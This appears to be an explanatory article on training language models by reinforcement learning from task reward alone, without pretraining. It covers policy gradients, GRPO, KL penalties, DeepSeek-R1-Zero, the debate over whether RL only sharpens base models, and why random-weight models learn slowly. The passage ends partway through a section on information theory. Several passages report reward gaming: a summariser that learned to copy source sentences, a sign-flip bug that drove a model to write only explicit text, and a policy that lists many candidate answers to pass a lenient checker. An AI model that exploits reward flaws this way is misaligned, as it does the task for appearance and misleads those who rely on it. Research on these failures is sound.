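# Training language models with reinforcement learning from task reward alone, without pretraining

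## What does it mean to train a language model on reward alone?

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers usually pretrain the network first, which means training it to predict a very large body of human writing. Many then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the network produces outputs, a program or a person gives each one a score, called a reward, and an algorithm changes the network to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on reward alone skips pretraining. The network starts with random weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), so its first outputs are random strings, and it learns only from the rewards.

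Elsewhere in RL, training normally starts from random behavior. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces RL with a thermostat that at first switches a heater on and off regardless of the temperature, then settles on a sensible rule after many rounds of trial and error. When Lambert turns to language models, the policy, which chooses the actions, starts as a pretrained model that can already write.

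### Tokens and pretraining

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the network outputs one probability for each token in the vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again, until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product:

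π(y) = π(y₁) × π(y₂ | y₁) × … × π(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the network gives human texts a high probability. At each position, the training program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The average of these values is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. A network that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8 per token, while one that gives the actual next token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.4 at that position. Every token in the text is the correct answer to one prediction, so a page of prose provides hundreds of correct answers.

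### Writing as a sequence of actions

RL describes a learner that moves from state to state by taking actions. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this description to text generation. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the model's set of next-token probabilities. One complete output is a rollout. Each chosen token is added to the text, so the current state and the action fully determine the next state, and all the randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens.

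The model usually receives its reward once, at the end of its output. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper on replacing human raters with AI ones, sets the reward to zero at every token before the last and gives the last token the score for the whole output. That score comes from a reward model, a second network that rates finished answers. A fixed rule can replace the reward model where answers are easy to check. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) checked final answers to maths problems against known solutions and ran generated programs against test cases. Rewards from such checks are task rewards. RL researchers call them sparse when they come only at the end and are usually zero.

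Lambert points out that one can also treat the entire output as a single action, which turns the sequence of choices into a one-step problem, called a "bandit" in reinforcement learning. The derivation gives the same basic learning rule either way.

### The policy gradient

Fix a prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces output y and r(y) for the reward that y earns. The aim is to find weights θ that make the average reward as large as possible:

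J(θ) = E[r(y)] = Σ π(y) r(y)

The sum is over every possible output. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, J is the success probability p, the chance that one rollout gets a reward of 1.

Improving θ in small steps requires the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest. The reward of a given output does not depend on the weights, so the only thing that changes with θ is π(y):

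∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can add up this sum directly. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁴⁷ different outputs of ten tokens. A rule from calculus gets round the problem: the gradient of log π(y) equals ∇π(y) divided by π(y), so ∇π(y) is the same as π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting gives

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

This is an average over outputs drawn from the policy itself, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The program generates a batch of rollouts, scores each one, multiplies each score by that rollout's ∇log π(y), and moves the weights in the direction of the mean. Williams published this method in 1992 as REINFORCE, and its descendants are called policy-gradient methods.

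Since π(y) is a product over tokens, log π(y) is a sum over tokens, and every token in the rollout gets the same multiplier r(y). This is why the token-by-token and single-action descriptions agree. It also makes the rule crude, because an update on a correct solution applies the same multiplier to a pointless line as to the line that solved the problem.

Pretraining follows a gradient very similar to the policy gradient. For a human text y, it moves the weights along ∇log π(y), with a multiplier of one. The policy gradient uses a text that the model has just written, and the multiplier is the reward. A rollout with a reward of zero therefore contributes nothing, and if every rollout in the batch fails, the estimated gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that RL cannot improve a policy that never samples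 a correct answer, because it receives no signal.

### Baselines, PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Practical algorithms keep this formula and add to it, mostly to reduce noise or to limit how far the policy moves.

A baseline is a number b that the algorithm subtracts from the reward, so that an output counts as good or bad relative to what the policy usually achieves. The multiplier becomes r(y) − b, which is negative for a below-average rollout and so lowers its probability. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the output being judged, because E[∇log π(y)] equals Σ ∇π(y), which is zero since the probabilities always sum to one. It reduces how much the gradient estimate varies from batch to batch. Lambert adds that this variation is greatest with sparse rewards, where samples score either 0 or 1.

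Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several update steps on each batch of rollouts. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old probability leaves a narrow band around 1, PPO removes the incentive to change that probability further. It usually also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates the remaining reward from an unfinished output and so provides a separate baseline for each token. Shen and colleagues note that the critic has to be about as large as the policy and becomes unstable when rewards are sparse or binary.

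Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each answer a multiplier equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets a multiplier of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

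A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before RL began. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own outputs, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The objective becomes E[r(y)] − β KL, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The penalty matters most when the score comes from a reward model, because reward models are accurate only on text similar to their training data. A rule-based checker largely avoids this problem, and Liu and colleagues remove the penalty, which also saves the memory that the reference model would occupy.

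When a policy starts from random weights, the penalty's effect depends on the reference model. A frozen copy of the starting policy would keep the new policy close to producing random strings. A pretrained reference would pull it towards human language, so it would no longer be learning from reward alone.

### Where human text can still enter

The KL penalty is one example of a wider problem with the phrase "from scratch", which researchers use for set-ups that differ a good deal in how much human writing reaches the policy by some other path.

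Human text can influence a policy most obviously through its initial weights, as in pretraining, but also through limits on which tokens it may choose and through the reward. In *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021) did not pretrain their policy, but for natural images they let it choose only words that GPT-2 rated as plausible continuations. Their reward came from a question-answering model trained on the task's human-written questions and answers. The abstract accordingly describes the result as learned "(almost) from scratch".

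The reward can also come from comparing the output with human writing. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li et al., 2025), the policy predicts the next sentence of a document and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the real continuation. This is formally RL with a right-or-wrong reward, but the information in the reward comes from the document.

| Path for human text | What it gives the policy | Example |
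|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The ability to write, and knowledge of the subject, before RL starts | DeepSeek-R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1*, which began from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Limit on allowed tokens | A short list of plausible next words at every step | GPT-2 as a filter in Martin and colleagues |
| Model that computes the reward | A score that reflects human language and judgements | The question-answering model in Martin and colleagues |
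| Reference texts | A target from human writing to match | The true next sentence in Li and colleagues |

One experiment can use several of these. Martin and colleagues appear in two rows, and Li and colleagues could appear in three because their policies start from pretrained models and go through supervised training on example instructions, and another language model judges whether the two sentences match.

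The strictest version of "from scratch" uses none of the four paths in the table. The policy starts with random weights and can choose any token, and a fixed rule computes the score without using human text, for instance by checking whether a sum is correct. Some human writing usually remains even then, because people tend to write the prompts and the vocabulary generally derives from a human corpus. Neither gives the policy a language prior, which is the knowledge of which token sequences make sense that it would need in order to write. Each of the four paths can supply some of that knowledge.

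### What "zero" means in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, is the best-known system whose name suggests starting from nothing. DeepSeek trained it using GRPO, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format, and described the process as "pure reinforcement learning". During training, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

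The "Zero" in R1-Zero refers to the absence of supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RL in which developers commonly train a model to imitate worked sample answers. DeepSeek-AI skipped this stage on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would find for itself. R1-Zero was still built on a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this text included a large amount of mathematics and code, and so a great deal of written-out reasoning, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

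R1-Zero's training sampled 16 answers to each question. At the starting score of 15.6%, a group of 16 would contain two or three correct answers on average, enough for GRPO to compare correct answers with incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 maths problems, without any RL, and found that it already produced remarks such as "wait" and proposals to check its own work. Many readers had credited this kind of self-correction to the RL stage.

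Other researchers have since adopted the word in DeepSeek's sense. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines "zero RL training" as RL that starts directly from a base model, without earlier supervised fine-tuning. The paper applies this method to ten pretrained models, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Mistral-7B, the weakest of the ten before this training, could already solve 21.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic questions.

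The label still misleads. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes R1-Zero as relying on RL "from an untrained base model", which is a contradiction, since a base model has already been pretrained. The same passage calls the omission of supervised examples a "cold-start approach", but DeepSeek-AI uses "cold start" for the few thousand supervised examples it added before RL when it built R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1. "Warm start" is a clearer name for that supervised stage. R1-Zero had no warm start but was fully pretrained, so its results are evidence about RL fine-tuning and don't show what reward can do for a network with random weights.

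## How does RL fine-tuning of a pretrained model differ from starting with random weights?

RL fine-tuning starts with a model that can already write, so the reward only has to make some of its texts more likely than others. A model with random weights would have to learn spelling, grammar and how answers relate to questions from that same reward. Researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2 with RL years before DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and a later paper listed two of those experiments under learning from scratch, although they started with a pretrained model.

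### GPT-2 and human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing book passages in a happy tone, continuing them with vivid physical description, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts. For the two style tasks, they first trained GPT-2 further on a corpus of books.

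No program can reliably check whether a passage is happy or a summary is good, so the reward came from people. A labeller read four outputs for the same prompt and picked the best. A reward model, which also started from GPT-2's weights, learned to give each output a score r. Its training made the labeller's choice b as probable as possible under the formula

P(b) = exp(r(y_b)) / Σ exp(r(yᵢ))

where the sum runs over the four outputs. PPO then trained the policy on two million sampled outputs to earn a high score, with a KL penalty.

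After training with 5,000 comparisons for each style task, labellers preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement over 5,000. For summaries, the researchers collected up to 60,000 comparisons, and the fine-tuned model learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts, though they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to its summaries.

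Copying earned reward because the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. The original model sometimes copied, and its summaries were accurate when it did, so RL made copying more common. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

In another run, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and together the two changes kept the policy close to natural language. Because labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write only that kind of text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and didn't notice the problem until it had finished.

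### Rewording customer-support replies

In *Unsupervised Contextual Paraphrase Generation using Lexical Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Garg, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) wanted a model that could reword the stock replies of customer-support agents. They took the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and trained it on 70,000 samples from real chats. Each sample contained the six latest messages and some nouns and verbs from the agent's next reply, and the model had to reproduce that reply.

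RL came afterwards and ran for only 400 steps of eight outputs each, which took two hours on one GPU. The reward averaged four automatic scores, which measured similarity in meaning to the agent's reply, fit with the conversation, difference in wording from the reply, and grammatical correctness. As in the earlier work, the objective included a KL penalty.

The average score rose from 0.722 to 0.753. All of the gain came from different wording, which rose from 0.560 to 0.742, while similarity in meaning fell from 0.732 to 0.671. Two annotators who rated 200 samples on a five-point scale saw a small improvement, from 3.85 to 4.00. A reward like this would be a poor guide for a randomly initialized model. GPT-2 without any chat training scored 0.954 for different wording because its replies had little to do with the agent's, and a random string of tokens would score about as well.

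### Training without task examples

Martin and colleagues discuss both experiments under the heading "Learning Language Models from scratch". The heading is wrong because, as they write themselves, both studies fine-tune pretrained GPT-2 models. They used "from scratch" to mean that neither study used "task-related data", only rewards.

The policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained by RL alone never learned from reference summaries, but its reward came from tens of thousands of human judgements about summaries. Garg and colleagues had no pairs of sentences marked as paraphrases, but their model had already been trained on 70,000 real replies from the same kind of chat. Avoiding labelled examples means nobody has to write them, but it doesn't show whether a policy could do without pretraining. The paragraph then cites Parisotto and colleagues (2020) for the difficulties these studies face,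 but that paper is about transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, trained by RL from random weights.

### What pretraining supplies

Pretraining contributes three things to RL. The most basic is that some rollouts succeed before RL begins. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, on 120 AIME problems and found that ten per cent of its attempts were right.

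Those successes were spread unevenly across problems. A common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem with success probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p had been 10% on every problem, the model would have solved 81% of them at least once in 16 attempts, but it solved 30%. On problems this hard, most groups of 16 rollouts would contain no success and provide no learning signal, so learning would depend on the minority of groups that contained one.

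A random network gives each of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs about the same tiny probability. Supervised examples can raise a low success rate. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this on problems that require four text operations in a row, such as rotating a string and changing its case. RL alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm start reached about 40%, and RL then raised accuracy to about 50% with half the total training tokens.

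Pretraining also gives the network internal features, which are patterns of activity that represent things like the topic of a sentence or the stage of a calculation. These features let success on one task improve performance on others. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), RL on a single well-chosen maths problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. One maths problem cannot have taught the model chemistry, so the model must already have had that knowledge, and the update probably changed a problem-solving approach that the subjects share.

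Zhang and colleagues found that after RL, Qwen3-4B began its solutions with "Alright, I have this problem". When they forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and changed nothing else, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL. The word helps because the base model has learned what kind of text tends to follow it. A network with random weights has not learned this, so making "Alright" more likely does nothing useful to the tokens after it. Similarly, if such a network solved a problem by luck, an RL update would make that solution more likely, but there would be no reason to expect it to help with a different problem.

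The remaining contribution is a reference model for the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that best balances reward against the penalty, where ρ is the reference model and β the weight of the penalty:

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)

RL fine-tuning multiplies each text's probability under the starting model, ρ, by a factor that grows with the text's reward. If ρ is pretrained, gibberish stays rare because ρ gives it almost no probability. If ρ is a random network, it gives nearly the same probability to all strings of a given length and drops out of the formula, so a sentence and a meaningless string of the same length become about equally likely if their rewards are equal.

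For a uniform reference over N possible outputs, the KL divergence is log N − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Penalising this divergence is therefore the same as rewarding the policy for being unpredictable. Ziegler and colleagues tried an entropy bonus in place of the usual penalty, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and got continuations such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". With neither penalty nor bonus they got "easily easily easily". Both runs started from a pretrained model, which stopped writing coherent English once the reference was removed.

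RL with checkable answers can often do without the penalty, and some researchers keep it but update the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run in which scores on programming problems suddenly collapsed. Training recovered after the researchers refreshed the reference model and restarted the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes. The early successes and the internal features can't be removed as the penalty can, because both are in the weights.

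### Does RL only sharpen the base model?

If the pretrained model already succeeds occasionally, RL may only make those successes more frequent. Researchers have debated this "sharpening" view since 2025, mostly using mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions. The RL-trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems with 128 attempts at each than the same model did after RL. In another RL run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256)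 fell. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse.

Yue and colleagues also took solutions from an RL-trained model and found that the base model assigned them about the same probability as its own more likely answers, although this test covered only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, by contrast raised the results at every number of attempts. They conclude that current RL methods find no new ways of reasoning and that the base model limits what the RL-trained model can solve.

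Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared which questions models solved before and after RL, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. One RL-trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes are due to luck, because a question solved once in thousands of attempts may go unsolved the next time, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. RL did make the model more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, the single-attempt success rate rose from 12% for the starting model to 96% for an earlier version of the RL-trained model, and both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

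Much depends on what it means for a solution to be "already in" the base model. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible string a nonzero probability. By that standard, a random network also contains every proof that fits within its length limit. Yue and colleagues accept that uniform sampling would eventually find a correct solution, but their claim is about what a base model finds in a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. So the dispute is about how far RL can raise a small success probability, and what help it needs.

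### Replies to the sharpening view

Some researchers have replied that a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and that this will happen often with hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a correct answer only if another model judges the reasoning correct too. Many of the base model's successes fail this test, while the RL-trained model's scores stay high. But lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the base model's successes. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 grade-school problems that their base model rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Their programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

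Zhang and colleagues tested sharpening directly by sampling from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which makes likely solutions likelier and unlikely ones rarer without any training. This brought no consistent gain on AIME. They then generated text with the base model but substituted the RL-trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. That recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Using the base model's most likely token at those positions recovered much less. The base model could generate the other 96% of the text unaided, but RL had evidently changed a few token choices rather than made the base model's already likely outputs more likely.

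The best evidence against a fixed limit comes from tasks where the base model almost never succeeds. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no solutions could have appeared in the pretraining text. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test passed, for about 100 steps, and switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole test set.

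In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pretraining. They pretrained a small transformer on chains of symbol replacements, such as turning "dff" into "b", and then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final symbol. The harder strings needed more steps than the output limit allowed. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after RL it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

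Because the researchers knew every rule, they could see how this happened. RL first made the single replacements more reliable. Later the model began to merge several replacements into one valid shortcut and reuse such shortcuts on new problems. It developed them only when its pretraining chains had organised the single steps into longer reductions. RL also started with easier material, since 60% of its training problems fitted within the output limit.

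Other experiments give conflicting results on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models with RL on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved larger puzzles and produced arithmetic expressions with structures that had not appeared in training. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on separate maths skills but accuracy near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts only if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part alone.

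A small number of worked solutions from a teacher can raise the limit on what a model learns to solve with RL. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) selected 20 problems at the edge of what a model could solve, trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran RL on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They did this three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the worked solutions came from outside the model, this result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' claim about RL alone.

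The experiments of Sun and of Abdulsalam are harder to reconcile with a strict limit, since in both, reward alone brought success on problems that the starting model had failed in every sampled attempt. But both relied on earlier training. Partial credit worked on the robot puzzles because Qwen could already read the rules of an unfamiliar language and write programs that passed some of the tests. A random network would rarely produce even a valid program. The small transformer had already learned the replacements that RL then taught it to combine. Wu and colleagues doubt that RL with checkable answers could unlock advanced reasoning even in GPT-2, which can already write English.

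## Why does a random model learn so slowly from reward, and what does that cost?

A random model learns slowly because it almost never writes an answer that earns a reward. Its success probability p falls exponentially as the correct answer gets longer, and most of the compute needed to learn from reward alone is due to p being so small at the start.

### One correct answer

Take a prompt with a single correct answer that is T tokens long, counting the end token, and a vocabulary of V tokens. A network with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so it gets each token right with a chance of about 1/V, and

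p = (1/V)ᵀ

With V = 50,000, about the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, and T = 5, p is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. A computer that sampled a million answers a second would need about ten billion years, on average, to produce the right one. With a vocabulary of only ten tokens, p is 10⁻⁵ and the same computer would need a tenth of a second. Random weights don't give exactly equal probabilities, but even if every correct token started out twice as likely as the average token, p would be only 32 times larger.

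Task design can change p greatly. If M outputs count as correct, p is M times larger, so a billion acceptable answers would cut the wait from ten billion years to ten years. Shortening the answer has a bigger effect, because each token removed multiplies p by 50,000, and a one-token answer has p = 2 × 10⁻⁵. A lenient checker also raises p. If it accepts a one-token answer anywhere in a 1,000-token output, a random string passes about 2% of the time, but the policy may then learn to list as many candidate answers as it can.

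Limiting the allowed tokens helps by reducing V. If a filter offered ten tokens at each step and the correct one were always among them, p in the five-token example would rise from 3 × 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻⁵. Martin and colleagues used GPT-2 to filter tokens this way, so their policy had far fewer strings to search than one with no help from a pretrained model.

Partial credit makes the search much smaller. If each correct token in the right position of a five-token answer earns a fifth of the reward, about one random rollout in 10,000 earns something, and one search through 3 × 10²³ strings becomes five searches through 50,000 tokens each. But the checker has to score partly correct answers, and in Sun and colleagues' robot puzzles a random string would almost always fail every test and so earn no partial credit.

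The value of p can be very low even with a small vocabulary. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) trained a three-million-parameter transformer with a 32-token vocabulary to find routes through mazes. Their sample route through a maze seven squares wide takes eight tokens, such as "RIGHT" and "DOWN", and a uniform policy would have a probability of about 10⁻¹² of writing it. The training mazes were 17 squares wide, and the researchers first trained the network on correct routes so that some rollouts would succeed when RL began.

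### The gradient shrinks with p

When only one output is correct and its reward is 1, the average reward J equals p. The rule from calculus that produced the policy gradient, ∇p = p ∇log p, then gives

∇J = p ∇log p

Here ∇log p is the gradient that supervised training on the correct answer would follow. On average, RL moves the weights in the same direction, but the step is p times as long. With the ten-token vocabulary, that makes it 100,000 times shorter. The formula also holds for several correct outputs if p is their total probability. In that case, as Tajwar and colleagues prove, ∇log p is the average of ∇log π(y) over successful rollouts.

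Short steps make for a long start. To see how long, treat training as continuous, with the weights moving at a rate equal to the gradient. The success probability then rises at these rates:

RL: dp/dt = p² |∇log p|²

Supervised training: dp/dt = p |∇log p|²

Suppose |∇log p|² stays near a constant c while p is small. (In the simplest model, which has one adjustable number for each possible output, c is about 1.) Solving the two equations from a starting value p₀ shows that RL takes a time of about 1/(c p₀) to reach a substantial success rate, while supervised training takes about ln(1/p₀)/c. Under RL, the first doubling of p takes half of that time, so a plot of the reward would look flat for most of the run and then rise suddenly.

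Tajwar and colleagues show that, on average, several training rules differ only in the weight that multiplies ∇p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) and puts GRPO between plain RL and supervised training. The same calculation, with c = 1, gives the escape times below.

| Training rule, with exact gradients | Weight on ∇p | Time to escape | V = 10, T = 5 | V = 50,000, T = 5 |
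|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL (REINFORCE) | 1 | about 1/p | 100,000 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | about 2/√p | 600 | 10¹² |
| Supervised training | 1/p | about ln(1/p) | 12 | 54 |

These times assume exact gradients, which average over every possible output, so sampling luck doesn't affect them. They also assume a fixed learning rate, the number that scales each step. With an exact gradient and a single prompt, a programmer could match the speed of supervised training by multiplying the learning rate by 1/p. In practice, the program has to estimate the gradient from samples, and a larger learning rate doesn't help when that estimate is zero.

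Image classification allows a direct comparison between supervised training and REINFORCE, because a classifier's answer is a single choice and either method can train it. Tajwar and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from random weights with 1,000 possible labels, which matches the worked example with V = 1,000 and T = 1. Supervised training improved steadily. REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for the correct label, stayed flat even with many samples per image. After 1,500 steps its success probability was still below 0.003, compared with 0.001 at the start. The researchers had tried eight learning rates between 0.001 and 1.

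GRPO learned more with more samples but remained well behind supervised training. MaxRL, a method introduced in the same paper, divides the sum of the successful rollouts' gradients by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts. It came close to supervised training with at least 1,024 samples per image, which is about 1/p for this network. With N rollouts, MaxRL's weight is (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p. This is close to 1/p when N is much larger than 1/p, but it can never exceed N. For the five-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000, no practical N would come near supervised training's weight.

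### When every rollout fails

A group of n rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about np when p is very small. With p = 10⁻⁵ and GRPO groups of 16, about one group in 6,000 contains a success. In that group, the correct answer gets a multiplier of √15, or about 3.9, and the update moves the policy towards it. The other groups contribute no gradient.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million rollouts, according to Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). If each attempt had a success probability of p = 10⁻⁵, that many attempts would produce about 53 successes. At p = 3 × 10⁻²⁴, the chance of even one success would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

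A random model learns little from its failures. Lowering the probability of one wrong string only spreads that probability over all the others, nearly all of which are also wrong. Giving every failure the same penalty doesn't help either, because the penalties cancel on average, as a baseline does, and leave only noise.

Pretrained models have the same problem when a task is too hard for them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on RL for language models, describes a run in which every attempt in every group failed and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

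More elaborate algorithms don't necessarily solve this problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compares four methods on a path-finding task that the base model never solved. Two of them give credit to individual steps by sampling several continuations from the middle of an answer and measuring how often they succeed. If no continuation succeeds, every step gets the same value. None of the four methods earned any reward, even though training with the two step-level methods lasted about five times as long as with the others. When the base model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods solved the task.

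### Rewards that barely vary

Pass/fail rewards are a special case of a more general problem, which Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For any reward between −1 and 1, they prove that the gradient for a prompt satisfies

|∇J| ≤ 6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs. The factor γ measures how strongly a small change in the weights can change the network's scores for the next token. If all the likely outputs earn about the same reward, σ is small and so is the gradient, however poor that reward may be.

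The proof splits the outputs by how far their reward lies from the average. Outputs within a distance c of the average have similar rewards, so together they contribute at most 2Lγc to the gradient. The rewards of the remaining outputs may differ widely, but by Chebyshev's inequality their total probability is at most σ²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγσ²/c². Setting c to σ^(2/3) makes both limits proportional to σ^(2/3), and their sum is the bound.

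In the worked example, with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and −1 for anything else, σ² is 4p(1 − p). At p = 10⁻⁵, σ^(2/3) is about 0.03. The actual gradient is proportional to p, so the bound is very loose here. But it also covers graded rewards and policies stuck at a mediocre reward rather than the lowest one. A similar bound holds for PPO.

Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets, including NarrativeQA, a set of questions about passages, contained many prompts for which the reward was low and hardly varied. The pretrained model often continued the prompt instead of doing the task, so nearly all its outputs scored about the same. RL changed the rewards for these prompts less than for others, while supervised training changed rewards much more evenly across prompts.

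On NarrativeQA, RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 for RL after a supervised stage. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus all made RL alone worse. After a supervised stage with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual training steps, RL still reached 96% of the reward it got after the full stage.

Those results could also reflect poor exploration, since the models may never have sampled a good answer. To separate the two explanations, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient by checking the reward of every label. They first trained small networks to spread their probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a label that was sometimes outside that set. RL struggled specifically on the examples where the rewarded label was outside the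 set, even with exact gradients. Supervised training quickly reached the highest reward on all of them.

The networks were trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradient. Adam didn't solve the problem because it rescales the combined gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing to the update compared with the others.

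For a linear classifier, Razin and colleagues also prove that RL needs a time of at least order 1/σ² to get such an example right, compared with at most order ln(1/σ) for supervised training. Since σ² is about 4p, this is the 1/p law again, in a setting simple enough for a full proof. (Other theorems on learning time come later.)

### How much a reward can teach

A pass/fail result is most informative when it is hard to predict. Information theory measures this by the entropy

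H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

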